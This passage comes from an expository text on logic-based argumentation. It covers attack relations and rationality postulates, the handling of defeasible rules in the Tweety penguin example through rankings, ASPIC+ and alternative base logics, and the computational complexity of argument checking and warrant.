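Amgoud and Besnard prove that every symmetric attack relation has this problem if it allows attacks only between arguments whose premises conflict. Suppose Δ has a minimal conflict with more than two formulas φ₁, …, φₙ. The arguments ⟨{φ₁}, φ₁⟩, …, ⟨{φₙ}, φₙ⟩ do not attack each other, because any two of the formulas are consistent. With a symmetric relation, every conflict-free set defends itself, so these arguments form an admissible set and some preferred extension contains them all. The conflict over Jones's seat has three formulas, so under rebuttal one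 could accept all of them: that he is a member, that he has resigned, and that someone who has resigned is not a member.

### Results for other attack relations

Gorogiannis and Hunter studied postulates of this kind for many combinations of attack relation and extension. According to the tutorial, they found that direct undercut guarantees consistent premises in every extension and that rebuttal does not. For the attack relations discussed so far, consistency depends on the extension as follows:

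| Attack relation | Grounded extension | Preferred and stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct undercut, direct defeater | always consistent | always consistent |
| Canonical undercut, undercut, defeater | always consistent | can be inconsistent |
| Rebuttal, defeating rebuttal | can be inconsistent | can be inconsistent |

The set E explains the failures in the middle row because it is also stable when the attacks are undercuts or defeaters in general.

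The grounded extension is safe in the first two rows because it contains only arguments from free formulas. If an argument uses a formula from a minimal conflict, the other formulas in that conflict can be used to build an argument that attacks it. Arguments from free formulas attack nothing, so they cannot defend any others.

The last row is the most surprising. In the tutorial's example, Δ = {a ∧ b, ¬a ∧ c}, the first formula gives an argument for b and the second gives an argument for c. Rebuttal covers only conflicts between claims, and Δ yields no argument for ¬b or ¬c, so neither argument is rebutted. Every extension therefore contains both, even though their premises contradict each other on a.

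The claims b and c are at least compatible. But rebuttal can also lead to contradictory claims, even when Δ is just {a, ¬a}. Let x be a letter that does not occur in Δ, and consider these arguments:

- ⟨{a}, a ∨ x⟩
- ⟨{a}, a ∨ ¬x⟩
- ⟨{¬a}, ¬a ∨ x⟩
- ⟨{¬a}, ¬a ∨ ¬x⟩

A rebuttal of the first argument would have to establish ¬a ∧ ¬x, but nothing in Δ concerns x. The others have no rebuttals for the same reason, so all four are in the grounded extension. Yet the first two claims together entail a, and the last two entail ¬a, so weakening each claim slightly prevents rebuttal but does not remove the contradiction.

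Besnard and Hunter's tutorial does not treat such failures as decisive. It suggests that a separate check, rather than the attack relation, might ensure consistency. García and Simari's concordance condition for dialectical trees is one example. Such a check would work, but it gives up part of the appeal of Dung's method, in which the attacks alone determine what one can accept.

The good results for direct attacks also hold outside classical logic. Arieli, Borg and Straßer allow any logic with a few basic rules of proof, including intuitionistic logic, in which some classical inferences are invalid. They also drop the requirement that premises be minimal and consistent. Direct undercut and direct defeat still satisfy consistency and closure for complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions. If the attack relation includes general undercuts or defeaters, neither postulate is guaranteed.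 *A postulate-driven study of logical argumentation* (2023) extends the analysis to knowledge bases with both strict and defeasible assumptions.

### Does the graph add anything?

If a graph satisfies the postulates because its extensions match the maximal consistent subsets of Δ, building it may be unnecessary, since one could find the subsets directly, as Rescher and Manor did in 1970. Amgoud and Besnard make this objection to all attack relations that satisfy their five postulates and allow attacks only where premises conflict.

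Amgoud and Besnard prove that the premises of a stable extension in such a graph form a maximal consistent subset. If every maximal consistent subset has an extension, the accepted claims are Rescher and Manor's inevitable consequences, and the graph adds nothing new. If only some of the subsets have one, the attack relation favours some ways of resolving the conflict over others. With Δ = {x, ¬x ∧ y}, for instance, one might accept x and reject ¬x, or the reverse, although Δ gives no reason for either choice. Amgoud and Besnard call such results arbitrary.

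Other extensions face the same dilemma. A preferred extension may use a consistent subset that is not even maximal, which Amgoud and Besnard also consider arbitrary. The grounded extension either contains only the arguments built from free formulas or leads one to accept some members of a minimal conflict but not others. Salem Benferhat, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had already studied the consequences of the free formulas in 1997 without using arguments. Amgoud and Besnard conclude that Dung's framework is "problematic when applied over a logical formalism".

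They also argue that defence is useless, because maximal conflict-free sets of arguments already correspond to the maximal consistent subsets. This objection fails for three-way conflicts. In the example of Ann and Bob, the set E is conflict-free even under direct undercut, since no single formula entails the negation of another. Some maximal conflict-free set therefore contains E and has contradictory premises. We can exclude E only because it cannot defend itself. The same happens with any minimal conflict of more than two formulas, as long as arguments with compatible premises do not attack each other.

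The rest of the charge is harder to answer, at least for someone who only wants to know which claims to accept. But Arieli and colleagues list the match as a desirable property, called "maximal consistency". On this view, two independent ways of handling inconsistency support each other when they give the same results, and any difference between the graph's results and those of the maximal consistent subsets would need to be justified.

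Such a justification may exist if Δ is not the only information available. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, extend ASPIC+ to cover classical arguments with preferences between them. If one source is more reliable than another, it is not arbitrary to favour the subsets that keep the more reliable source's statements. They also see defeasible inference rules as evidence of their framework's generality. In both replies, they concede something to Amgoud and Besnard, whose results concern deductive arguments from premises of equal standing, the setting Besnard and Hunter chose for their theory.

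Another reply is that arguments are more helpful in a discussion than a list of maximal consistent subsets. Marcello D'Agostino and Modgil value the argument-based account because it describes both how one person reasons with arguments and counterarguments and how several people or programs can reason together in a dialogue. An editor who asks why the paper can't assert that Jones is a member needs to be told that he may have resigned. The graph has a node for this objection, while the five subsets in the table contain it only implicitly. This reply supports using arguments, but not necessarily extensions, since a tree shows the objection at least as clearly.

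In their tutorial, Besnard and Hunter blame the practice of generating every possible argument. In real disputes, people make only some of the arguments available to them. For a dialogue with the same form as the one about Jones, Besnard and Hunter consider it reasonable to stop after the colleague's objection that he has resigned. The two sides' combined premises also support the reply that he is a member and so has not resigned, but nobody has to make it. A graph with only the first two arguments has one extension, which contains the colleague's objection and not the editor's argument, whereas a graph with all the arguments from Δ has three conflicting extensions.

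Selecting arguments also makes more graphs possible. No knowledge base generates a graph of just two arguments attacking each other, like the one for the doctor's two treatments. Even Δ = {a, ¬a} yields further arguments with weaker claims. Representing the doctor's dilemma in classical logic therefore requires choosing which arguments to include.

But the choice of arguments can change the outcome, so it needs a principle. The tutorial suggests using information about the audience, the sources or the participants' aims, and describes the topic as underdeveloped. Without such a principle, leaving out the editor's reply is just as arbitrary as favouring one maximal consistent subset over the others.

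A graph can also be used to rank arguments by strength instead of sorting them into extensions, and *Ranking-Based Argumentation Semantics Applied to Logical Argumentation* examines methods that do this. Many of these methods yield culpability measures, which score how much each formula contributes to the inconsistency of Δ. In the rumour example, such a measure would presumably give r the highest score, because r is in both minimal conflicts. The inevitable consequences do not contain this information, although one could also get it by counting the minimal conflicts that contain each formula.

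## Rules with exceptions and priorities between premises

The dispute over Simon Jones is about whether particular statements are true. Much everyday knowledge consists instead of general rules, such as that birds fly, witnesses tell the truth, and goods ordered three months ago have arrived. These rules have exceptions, but people keep using them after finding one. Classical logic has no connective that means "normally", so anyone using such a rule in an argument tree has to write it as a material conditional and handle the exceptions in some other way.

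### A penguin in the knowledge base

The standard test case is a penguin called Tweety. Let p stand for "Tweety is a penguin", b for "Tweety is a bird" and f for "Tweety flies". The knowledge base Δ has four formulas:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| p | Tweety is a penguin. |
| p → b | If Tweety is a penguin, it is a bird. |
| b → f | If Tweety is a bird, it flies. |
| p → ¬f | If Tweety is a penguin, it does not fly. |

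Most people conclude that Tweety does not fly, because penguins are an exception to the rule about birds. But neither f nor ¬f is warranted. This is the tree for ¬f:

- ⟨{p, p → ¬f}, ¬f⟩: Tweety is a penguin, so it does not fly. **Defeated**
  - ⟨{p → b, b → f}, ◇⟩: penguins are birds and birds fly, so your premises are not both true. **Undefeated**

And this is the tree for f:

- ⟨{p, p → b, b → f}, f⟩: Tweety is a penguin, so it is a bird, so it flies. **Defeated**
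  - ⟨{p → ¬f}, ◇⟩: penguins do not fly, so your premises are not all true. **Undefeated**

The four formulas form a single minimal conflict, so every argument that uses one of them is defeated, as in the original Jones example. We can't even conclude that Tweety is a penguin, because p faces the objection ⟨{p → b, b → f, p → ¬f}, ¬p⟩. By this objection, Tweety is not a penguin, since if it were, it would both fly and not fly.

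This objection uses the contrapositives of the conditionals. In classical logic, b → f is equivalent to ¬f → ¬b, so a rule for inferring that a bird flies is also a rule for inferring that an animal that does not fly is not a bird. This is harmless unless the rule has exceptions, in which case the contrapositive fails for exactly those exceptions.

All four formulas in Δ also count equally. Most people would accept the argument ⟨{p, p → b, p → ¬f}, ¬(b → f)⟩, whose conclusion is that Tweety is a counterexample to the rule about birds, but nothing in Δ favours it over the arguments against the other three formulas. The maximal consistent subsets of Δ don't help either. Two of the four entail ¬f, one entails f, and the one without p entails neither.

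### Adding a normality assumption

The usual repair is to write the exception into the rule. Let n stand for "Tweety is a normal bird with respect to flying". We replace b → f with b ∧ n → f, then add the assumption n and the formula p → ¬n, which means that penguins are not normal in this respect. Hunter compares the technique to the abnormality predicates of circumscription, a non-monotonic logic that John McCarthy published in 1980.

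The repair works well as long as nobody mentions penguins. If Δ contains b in place of p, it is consistent and f is warranted. Adding p should then overturn f and establish ¬f, but it achieves only the first of these. The base with p has two minimal conflicts, {p, n, p → ¬n} and {p, p → b, b ∧ n → f, n, p → ¬f}, and the tree for ¬f is:

- ⟨{p, p → ¬f}, ¬f⟩: Tweety is a penguin, so it does not fly. **Defeated**
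  - ⟨{p → b, b ∧ n → f, n}, ◇⟩: penguins are birds, and Tweety is a normal bird, so your premises are not both true. **Defeated**
    - ⟨{p, p → ¬n}, ◇⟩: Tweety is a penguin, so it is not a normal bird. **Undefeated**
  - ⟨{n, p → ¬n}, ◇⟩: Tweety is a normal bird and penguins are not, so it is not a penguin. **Undefeated**

The upper branch works as intended, since the old objection now depends on n and can be answered with the formula about penguins. But the contrapositive of that formula gives a new objection, which uses the assumption n to attack the observation p. The only canonical reply is ⟨{p}, ◇⟩, which is excluded because p is already in the root. So ¬f is still unwarranted.

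### Ranking the assumption

We would not take the presumption that Tweety is a normal bird as evidence that it is not a penguin. One way to record this is to rank that presumption, n, below the other formulas. We then define an argument's strength as that of its weakest premise, and an undercut fails if it is strictly weaker than its target.

Both undercuts of the argument for ¬f use n, while the argument uses only formulas from the upper layer. Both attacks therefore fail, which leaves only the root of the tree, and ¬f is warranted. The formula p is warranted for the same reason. The argument for f depends on n, and its two undercuts, ⟨{p → ¬n}, ◇⟩ and ⟨{p → ¬f}, ◇⟩, are both stronger than it, so f is unwarranted.

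Ranking b → f lowest in the original four-formula base would also have made ¬f warranted, but the normality assumption is useful when the rule covers many animals. In predicate logic, a single penguin makes "all birds fly" false, so the facts about Tweety would defeat the argument that a particular sparrow flies. If each bird has its own normality assumption, Tweety's fails without affecting the sparrow's.

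### Protected facts and failed attacks

Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol developed both ideas, protection and ranking, in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-Based Argumentation* (1998). They divide the knowledge base into a core K, which must be consistent, and a set E of defeasible beliefs. Their arguments differ from Besnard and Hunter's only in the role of K. The support comes from E alone, but it must be consistent with K and must entail the claim when combined with K. Since the formulas in K never appear in a support, no argument can attack them.

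For Tweety, we can put everything except n into K. The core then entails ¬n, so no argument can use n, and ¬f follows from the core with an empty support. Protecting these formulas resolves the conflict without any ranking. We could not do the same with the original four formulas, because a core has to be consistent.

When the beliefs in E differ in certainty, Amgoud and Cayrol sort them into layers and give each argument the level of its least certain premise. A counterargument then counts as an attack only if its target is not strictly preferred to it under this ranking, and Dung's definitions of defence and extensions apply to the remaining attacks. An argument can therefore survive because it is stronger than its attackers or because other arguments defend it. In one of their examples, the most certain layer is {a, ¬a}, the next contains a → b and the last contains ¬b. The argument for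 b from a and a → b withstands the weaker rebuttal ⟨{¬b}, ¬b⟩. It would need other arguments to defend it against the undercut ⟨{¬a}, ¬a⟩, which is stronger because its premise is in the top layer.

Modgil and Prakken also distinguish premises that nobody can attack, which they call axioms, from ordinary premises. They disagree with Amgoud and Cayrol about what to compare an attacker's strength with, and an example of the same form as one by Amgoud and Srdjan Vesic shows why this matters. Suppose that the report of Jones's resignation is more reliable than both the record of his membership and the rule that resigning ends it. The argument "he is a member, so he has not resigned" is too weak to defeat the report itself. But it also attacks the argument "he has resigned and is still a member, so the rule is false". That argument relies on the record of his membership, so as a whole it is no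 stronger than its attacker, and the attack succeeds. The attack on "he has resigned, so he is not a member" succeeds in the same way. Once both arguments are defeated, a stable extension can contain all three premises, that he has resigned, that he is a member and that resigning ends membership.

The mistake is to let a weak premise affect whether an attack on a strong one succeeds. Modgil and Prakken compare the attacker only with the premise it denies, here the report of the resignation, so all these attacks fail. They prove that, with this comparison, classical arguments satisfy the rationality postulates if the ranking of arguments meets some modest conditions.

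Their solution works for direct undercuts, but a canonical undercut does not target a particular premise. Suppose we add ¬f → w, "if Tweety does not fly, it swims", to the ranked base in a layer below n. The argument for w then has a weaker premise than ⟨{n, p → ¬n}, ◇⟩, so that objection succeeds against it. The objection disputes only that Tweety is a penguin, which is warranted, yet it makes w unwarranted. A ranking that compares whole arguments is therefore not safe to add to argument trees.

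It can also matter which of Modgil and Prakken's two ways of comparing sets of premises is used. Under the elitist comparison, a set is weaker than another if one of its premises is weaker than every premise in the other. When premises are ranked in layers, this means comparing the weakest premise in each set. Under the democratic comparison, a set is weaker than another if every one of its premises is weaker than some premise in the other. The democratic comparison would undo the repair, because {n, p → ¬n} is weaker than {p} only if p → ¬n is weaker than p, and p → ¬n is in the same layer as p. The objection would succeed again unless p → ¬n were an axiom, since the comparison ignores axioms.

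Modgil and Prakken prove that, with the elitist comparison, the stable extensions correspond exactly to what Gerhard Brewka called preferred subtheories in 1989. One constructs a preferred subtheory by taking a maximal consistent subset of the top layer, adding as much of the next layer as consistency allows, and continuing downwards. Amgoud and Cayrol had shown that every preferred subtheory yields a stable extension, but the Jones example shows that their comparison can also allow stable extensions that correspond to no preferred subtheory. Without a ranking, the repaired penguin base has five maximal consistent subsets, of which three entail ¬f. With n at the bottom, it has one preferred subtheory, which contains everything except n.

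### Where the ranking comes from

Besnard and Hunter do without a ranking of the premises, as in the dispute over Jones, because someone would have to find and check it. They still call priorities important in some situations where they are available, but want a theory of argumentation that works without them.

Modgil and Prakken reply that classical logic cannot settle a conflict by itself, so an argument system based on it must take preferences from elsewhere to resolve one. The penguin example supports this, because Δ already contains every relevant fact about Tweety, and adding more formulas of equal priority would not have helped unless they provided a further argument for one side.

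A ranking can come from many sources. Modgil and Prakken (2017), in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, mention the reliability of witnesses and sensors, the probability of a rule, the date on which someone learned it and legal precedence. A ranking need not be complete. In a logic that Nico Roos described in 1992, reissued in 2024 as *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, one resolves a contradiction by giving up the least reliable premise behind it. If the reliability order leaves open which premise that is, he considers every way of completing the order and accepts only what follows in all cases. Even a partial order can rule out some combinations of premises. Suppose the premises are a, ¬a, b and ¬b, and we know only that a is less reliable than ¬b and that b is less reliable than ¬a. Then we cannot keep both a and b under any completion of the order.

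But a ranking of single premises does not determine how to rank arguments, and two of Modgil and Prakken's examples suggest that no one method is right for every subject. In the first, snoring in a library counts as misbehaviour, people who misbehave may be denied access, and professors may not be denied access. The first rule is the weakest and the second the strongest. If we compare the weakest elements of the two arguments, a snoring professor keeps access. If we compare only the last rule in each, the professor loses it, and some authors prefer this result because the conflict is between the two rules about access. The second example has the same structure and ranking. People born in Scotland are usually Scottish, Scots usually like whisky, and fitness lovers usually do not. For a fitness lover born in Scotland, the doubt about whether he is Scottish should carry over to whether he likes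 whisky, so comparing the weakest elements seems right here.

Besnard and Hunter's arguments allow only comparisons of the first kind, because they do not include a proof and so have no last rule.

### An uncertain observation

Prakken, in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, uses the example of Tweety the penguin to argue that classical argumentation cannot model some common forms of defeasible reasoning in a natural way. He begins with a version in which every statement is open to attack. He objects that one can then argue against each statement, whereas a person reasoning about Tweety takes the statements as given and wants to know what follows. (Prakken is wrong to call his set of statements minimally inconsistent, but each statement belongs to some minimal conflict, so the objection stands.) He accepts that protecting the statements from attack solves this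 problem, and then changes the example.

In practice nobody is simply given the fact that Tweety is a penguin. Somebody saw it, or read it in a database, and such sources are reliable only under normal conditions. Slightly simplified, Prakken's new version replaces p with three formulas:

- o: somebody observed Tweety to be a penguin.
- o ∧ m → p: if so, and if the observation was normal, Tweety is a penguin.
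- m: the observation was normal.

Let the two assumptions m and n be open to attack and protect everything else. Supports then need to list only the assumptions:

- ⟨{m}, ¬f⟩: the observation was normal, so Tweety is a penguin, so it does not fly. **Defeated**
  - ⟨{n}, ◇⟩: Tweety is a normal bird, so it is not a penguin, so the observation was not normal. **Undefeated**

Protection no longer helps, because the conflict is now between two assumptions. Ranking m above n would restore ¬f, but Prakken regards this as ad hoc, since he sees no general principle behind it. One candidate principle is that perception deserves more trust than other defeasible reasoning. He answers that the reliability of perception varies with the circumstances, as research on eyewitnesses shows. The principle would also fail to explain why the fact that penguins are unusual birds should be any reason to think that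 somebody misidentified one.

Specificity doesn't provide a principle either. It ranks what we know about penguins above what we know about birds, but it doesn't rank what we know about birds against observations. Perhaps the relevant difference is that being a penguin explains why Tweety is not a normal bird, while being a normal bird would not explain a faulty observation. The material conditional p → ¬n does not represent the direction of explanation.

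Backward reasoning is not always wrong, however. If somebody had watched Tweety fly away, that would be a good reason to doubt that it is a penguin, and the inference would use p → ¬f backwards. Relying on n is a problem because nobody observed it.

Prakken finds the same fault in Hunter's 2008 proposal for formalising the rule that experts are truthful unless they have a vested interest. The proposal has two formulas, "if someone is an expert, he is truthful" and "if someone is an expert with a vested interest, he is not truthful". Together they entail that no expert has a vested interest, so adding the premise that a particular expert has one produces a contradiction.

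Prakken's other evidence comes from three substantial case studies of real legal arguments that he carried out and two more that he supervised. In all five, the arguments mixed deductive with defeasible steps, and attacks on premises played no significant part. When someone challenged a premise, the other side nearly always supported it with a defeasible argument, and the dispute moved to that argument. He concludes that purely deductive models suit only a minority of argumentation problems. He chose the cases himself and they all come from law, so they are better evidence about legal argument than about argument in general.

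### Rules that are not formulas

Prakken's alternative is to make "birds fly" a rule of inference instead of a formula. In ASPIC+, b ⇒ f means that one may infer f from b if there is no good reason not to. The rule is neither true nor false and has no contrapositive. With the defeasible rules o ⇒ p, b ⇒ f and p ⇒ ¬f and the strict rule p → b, we can infer from the observation o that Tweety is a penguin, and then both that it flies and that it does not. The arguments for these last two conclusions rebut each other. We can resolve the conflict by preferring the rule about penguins, or by adding an undercutter of Pollock's kind, an argument that b ⇒ f does not apply to penguins. There is no argument against p in either case.

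This works because nobody has to assert that the rule applies. In the classical version, n is a premise from which one can argue that Tweety is not a penguin. In ASPIC+, there is no such premise, because a defeasible rule applies until somebody shows that it doesn't. If one kept n as a premise and p → ¬n as a strict rule, the argument from n to ¬p would return, because ASPIC+ normally requires the contrapositive of each strict rule to guarantee consistent results. Prakken notes a similar difficulty in assumption-based argumentation, which uses only strict rules and disputable assumptions.

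According to Modgil and Prakken, logicians agree that the defeasible rule "if p then normally q" does not deductively entail "if not q then normally not p", but they disagree about whether it is reasonable to infer the second from the first defeasibly. Hunter reports two of Caminada's counterexamples to this inference. Men usually do not have beards, but it does not follow that someone with a beard is not a man. Someone who buys a lottery ticket normally wins nothing, but it does not follow that a winner bought no ticket.

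Caminada distinguishes rules that describe the world from rules that partly create it, such as regulations. Suppose that goods ordered three months ago have probably arrived, that goods which have arrived probably have a customs document, and that goods listed as unfulfilled probably lack one. If goods ordered three months ago are listed as unfulfilled, it is reasonable to infer that they have not arrived. The library's rules have the same form, but the fact that professors cannot lose access is no reason to think that a snoring professor is behaving well. The distinction is useful but incomplete, since the rule about beards describes the world and still can't be used to reason backwards.

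### Changing the logic underneath

Hunter accepts that rules with exceptions need careful treatment, but thinks deductive argumentation can provide it. An argument still consists of premises that entail a claim, but one can choose which logic defines "entail". Hunter calls this the base logic, and classical logic is only one option.

The weakest base logic he considers is simple logic, which can only apply rules forwards. Under its strict definition, a fact alone is not an argument for itself. Without any ranking, the repaired penguin base gives an argument for ¬n from p and p → ¬n. This argument has no counterargument, because no rule concludes n or ¬p. It undercuts the argument for f by contradicting a condition of the rule b ∧ n → f, which leaves the argument for ¬f unopposed. Prakken's uncertain observation changes nothing, because no rule concludes ¬m.

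So a different base logic can solve both versions of the example, but simple logic does so by always ranking a derived conclusion above a bare fact. In the original Jones example, we would conclude that he is no longer a member and that the paper must keep quiet, because his membership is given as a fact and his loss of it is derived from a rule. We would conclude the same if his membership were certain and his resignation were a rumour with no rule against it. Simple logic also cannot use the rule that penguins are birds to infer that an animal that is not a bird is not a penguin, although the rule has no exceptions.

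Default logic, which Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980, is a richer option that adds default rules to classical logic. Each rule has a precondition, a justification and a consequent, and one may infer the consequent if the precondition holds and the justification is consistent with what one accepts. In Hunter's version of the rule about birds, the precondition is that Tweety is a bird, the justification is that it is not a penguin and does fly, and the consequent is that it flies. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can argue that it flies. A counterargument can contradict the justification, for instance by showing that Tweety is a penguin. If the only evidence that Tweety is a bird is that it is a penguin, there is no argument that it flies, because the premises contradict the justification.

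This answers Prakken's example but concedes much of his case. A default rule is a defeasible rule of inference, and attacking its justification means attacking the use of the rule, much as an undercutter does in ASPIC+. Hunter preserves the general form of deductive argumentation but not the adequacy of classical logic. He still maintains that classical logic can handle defeasible knowledge with explicit normality assumptions, but in the penguin example these assumptions also need a ranking, and the uncertain observation leaves open which ranking to choose.

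A third family, the conditional logics, adds a connective for "if … then normally". Hunter uses System P, which Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor published in 1990. Under one of its rules, if A normally implies both B and C, then A and B together normally imply C. Penguins are normally birds and normally do not fly, so penguins that are birds normally do not fly. In Hunter's definition, an argument can rebut another only if its condition is at least as specific. The argument about penguins that are birds therefore rebuts the argument that birds normally fly, but not the other way round. This makes the preference for specific information part of the definition of attack, whereas the classical version needed a ranking to express it. System P does not allow contraposition in general, but the three statements about birds and penguins do imply that things that fly are normally not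 penguins.

The best choice also depends on what a rule means. "Birds fly" may mean that most birds fly, that birds fly in most normal situations, that most birds are able to fly or that a prototypical bird flies. Hunter gives a harder example, "birds lay eggs". Half of birds are male, so this rule cannot mean that most birds lay eggs or are able to. It may mean that most bird species reproduce by laying eggs, but we cannot infer from this whether a particular bird will ever lay one.

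## How hard arguments and warrant are to compute

The five formulas about Simon Jones have only 32 subsets, so one can find every support by hand. Fifty formulas have more than 10¹⁵ subsets, and an exhaustive search would have to test each one for consistency and entailment. Better methods often avoid most of this work, but complexity theory suggests that none avoids it in every case.

### Six complexity classes

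A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that one can solve with limited resources. Six of them matter here:

- **P**: an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input.
- **NP**: every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Consistency is an example, because an assignment that makes all the formulas true proves it.
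- **coNP**: every "no" has such a proof. Entailment is an example, because an assignment that makes Φ true and α false proves that Φ does not entail α.
- **DP**: the problem asks whether an NP problem and a coNP problem both have the answer "yes".
- **Σ₂ᵖ**: as in NP, every "yes" has a short proof, but the check may use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP problem in one step.
- **PSPACE**: an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

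DP contains NP and coNP, Σ₂ᵖ contains DP, and PSPACE contains them all. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently, so it is one of the hardest problems in the class. Most computer scientists expect the six classes to differ, but nobody has proved even that P and NP differ.

### Checking a given argument

Suppose somebody proposes a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩ with n premises. *Complexity of logic-based argumentation in Post's framework* restates the three conditions on an argument as tests of consistency:

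- Φ is consistent.
- Φ ∪ {¬α} is inconsistent.
- For each premise φ, the other premises are consistent with ¬α.

This makes n + 2 tests. Of these, n + 1 check that a set is consistent. One satisfying assignment proves each set consistent, so together these tests form an NP problem. The remaining test, for the inconsistency of Φ ∪ {¬α}, is a coNP problem. Checking an argument combines the two, so it belongs to DP. For the colleague's argument that the paper must keep quiet, four assignments are enough for the NP part. The coNP part requires ruling out all eight assignments to p, q and r, and with 30 letters there would be more than a billion.

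Checking a given argument is also DP-complete. *Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation* (Creignou, Egly and Schmidt, 2018) shows this with a short translation from the DP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of clauses is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one clause is removed. The translation replaces every clause C with C ∨ u, where u is a new letter, and the question becomes whether the resulting formulas are the support of an argument for u. These formulas are always consistent, because making u true satisfies them all. When u is false, each C ∨ u reduces to C, so the formulas entail u exactly when the original clauses are inconsistent. Every formula is needed for the entailment exactly when removing any one of the original clauses restores consistency.

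### Finding an argument

Deciding whether Δ contains any support for a claim is harder. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud proved in 2003 that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is in Σ₂ᵖ because a support is a short proof that the answer is yes, and an algorithm with an oracle for consistency can check that proof in polynomial time.

The proof that the problem is among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ starts from formulas of the form ∃X∀Y β. Such a formula is true if some assignment of values to the letters in X makes β true whatever values the letters in Y take. The translation puts x and ¬x into Δ for every letter x in X, and takes β as the claim. A consistent subset of Δ then assigns values to some of the letters in X, and it entails β exactly when those values make β true whatever values the other letters take.

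For example, suppose a fête will succeed if it rains and there is a tent, or if it stays dry and there is ice cream. With t for the tent, i for the ice cream and y for rain, β is (y ∧ t) ∨ (¬y ∧ i). The organisers control the tent and the ice cream but not the rain, so Δ = {t, ¬t, i, ¬i}. The only argument for success is ⟨{t, i}, β⟩, which corresponds to providing both the tent and the ice cream, the only plan that works in any weather.

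The premises in this translation are very simple, and it is easy to check whether a set of them is consistent. The difficulty comes from choosing among exponentially many sets and testing whether a set entails the claim. Requiring the set to be minimal does not add to the difficulty, because one can reduce any consistent set that entails the claim to a minimal one by removing superfluous premises.

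Creignou and colleagues also relate the problem to abduction, the search for an explanation of an observation. In medical diagnosis, for example, let φ describe how diseases cause symptoms, H be the set of possible diseases and q be the observed symptom. An explanation is a set of diseases that is consistent with φ and, together with φ, entails q. Such a set exists exactly when the knowledge base {φ} ∪ H contains an argument for q ∧ φ. Because the claim includes φ, the support must entail the medical background as well as the symptom. A similar translation works in the other direction, so finding an argument is as hard as finding an explanation.

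### Relevance and the number of arguments

Relevance is the problem of deciding whether a given formula belongs to any support for a claim, for instance whether a witness's statement contributes to the case at all. It is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The speaker who must quit his job because he is retiring also likes paprika. Adding this to his premises preserves the conclusion, but it belongs to no support because supports must be minimal. The opposite problem, whether some argument does not use the formula, is easier to reason about, because one can delete the formula from Δ and look for an argument in what remains.

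*Complexity of logic-based argumentation in Post's framework* shows that if formulas contain only "and" and "or", with no negation, deciding whether an argument exists is coNP-complete. Oddly, checking a given argument is still DP-complete, and so potentially harder. All such formulas are true when every letter is true, so Δ is consistent, and an argument exists exactly when Δ as a whole entails the claim. Checking a given argument also requires verifying that no formula in its support is superfluous.

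Listing all the arguments for a claim can take exponential time because there are so many. Suppose Δ contains the claim that nobody was in the office on at least one of the last twenty working days. For each day, Δ also contains a report that Ann was in and a separate report that Bob was in. Choosing one report for each day gives a canonical undercut for the argument based on that claim, so the argument has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, canonical undercuts, although Δ has only 41 formulas. A complete argument tree includes them all, but one is enough to mark the root as defeated, since none has a reply that adds a new formula.

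### Deciding whether a claim is warranted

Gorogiannis and Hirsch (2010) prove in *The complexity of the warranted formula problem in propositional argumentation* that deciding whether a claim is warranted is PSPACE-complete under two natural definitions of warrant. Both definitions use recursive defeat, as the marking rule does.

For Besnard and Hunter's marking rule, one can see why polynomial memory is enough. To mark a node with support Φ, a program can proceed as follows:

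1. Take the subsets Ψ of Δ one at a time.
2. Check whether ⟨Ψ, ¬⋀Φ⟩ is an argument and whether Ψ contains a formula that is new to the branch. If not, go on to the next subset.
3. If so, Ψ is the support of a child. Mark the child by the same procedure, then erase everything about it except its mark.
4. If the child is undefeated, mark the node as defeated and stop. If no subset yields an undefeated child, mark the node as undefeated.

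The program stores only one branch at a time. A branch has at most |Δ| nodes, and one bit per formula in Δ is enough to record each node's support, so the branch takes at most |Δ|² bits. A child's claim need not be stored, because its parent determines it. The checks also need only polynomial memory. To decide whether a claim is warranted, the program applies the procedure to each argument for the claim in turn.

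The procedure can be slow even though it uses little memory. When the formulas in Δ are all incompatible with one another, the tree for one of them has 986,410 nodes if there are ten formulas and more than 3 × 10¹⁷ if there are twenty. With twenty formulas, the program would store at most twenty supports at once, but visiting every node would be impractical. Stopping at the first undefeated child greatly reduces the work in many trees, but not in the worst ones.

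The marking rule also suggests why the problem is PSPACE-hard. The root is undefeated if for every objection there is a reply such that for every objection to that reply there is a further reply, and so on down the tree. A Σ₂ᵖ problem has only one change from "there is" to "for every", but the number of changes in a tree can grow with Δ. The standard PSPACE-complete problem is deciding the truth of quantified Boolean formulas, which can switch between ∃ and ∀ any number of times. A proof would still have to show that argument trees can encode every such formula.

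Besnard and colleagues obtain upper bounds for related problems, placing several problems about argument trees in Σ₂ᵖ and the corresponding problems about complete trees one level higher, in Σ₃ᵖ. These bounds are consistent with the PSPACE result because Besnard and colleagues treat the nodes of the tree as part of the input. An algorithm that is efficient relative to the size of a tree with 986,410 nodes may still be very inefficient relative to the size of the ten formulas it is built from.

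### Encoding arguments as quantified Boolean formulas

One practical approach is to translate the whole problem into a form that existing software can solve. Besnard and colleagues use quantified Boolean formulas, in which ∃p means "for some truth value of p" and ∀p means "for both truth values of p". For example, ∀p∃q (p ↔ q) is true because q can have the same value as p, while ∃p∀q (p ↔ q) is false.

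Let Δ = {δ₁, …, δₙ}. For each formula δᵢ, introduce a new letter gᵢ that means "δᵢ is in the support". Let V be the set of letters in Δ and α. The building block of the encoding is

E(Δ, α) = ∀V (((g₁ → δ₁) ∧ … ∧ (gₙ → δₙ)) → α).

If gᵢ is true, gᵢ → δᵢ is equivalent to δᵢ. If gᵢ is false, gᵢ → δᵢ is true automatically and δᵢ plays no part. E(Δ, α) is therefore true exactly when the selected formulas entail α. If Φ is the set of selected formulas, this is the formula for "⟨Φ, α⟩ is an argument":

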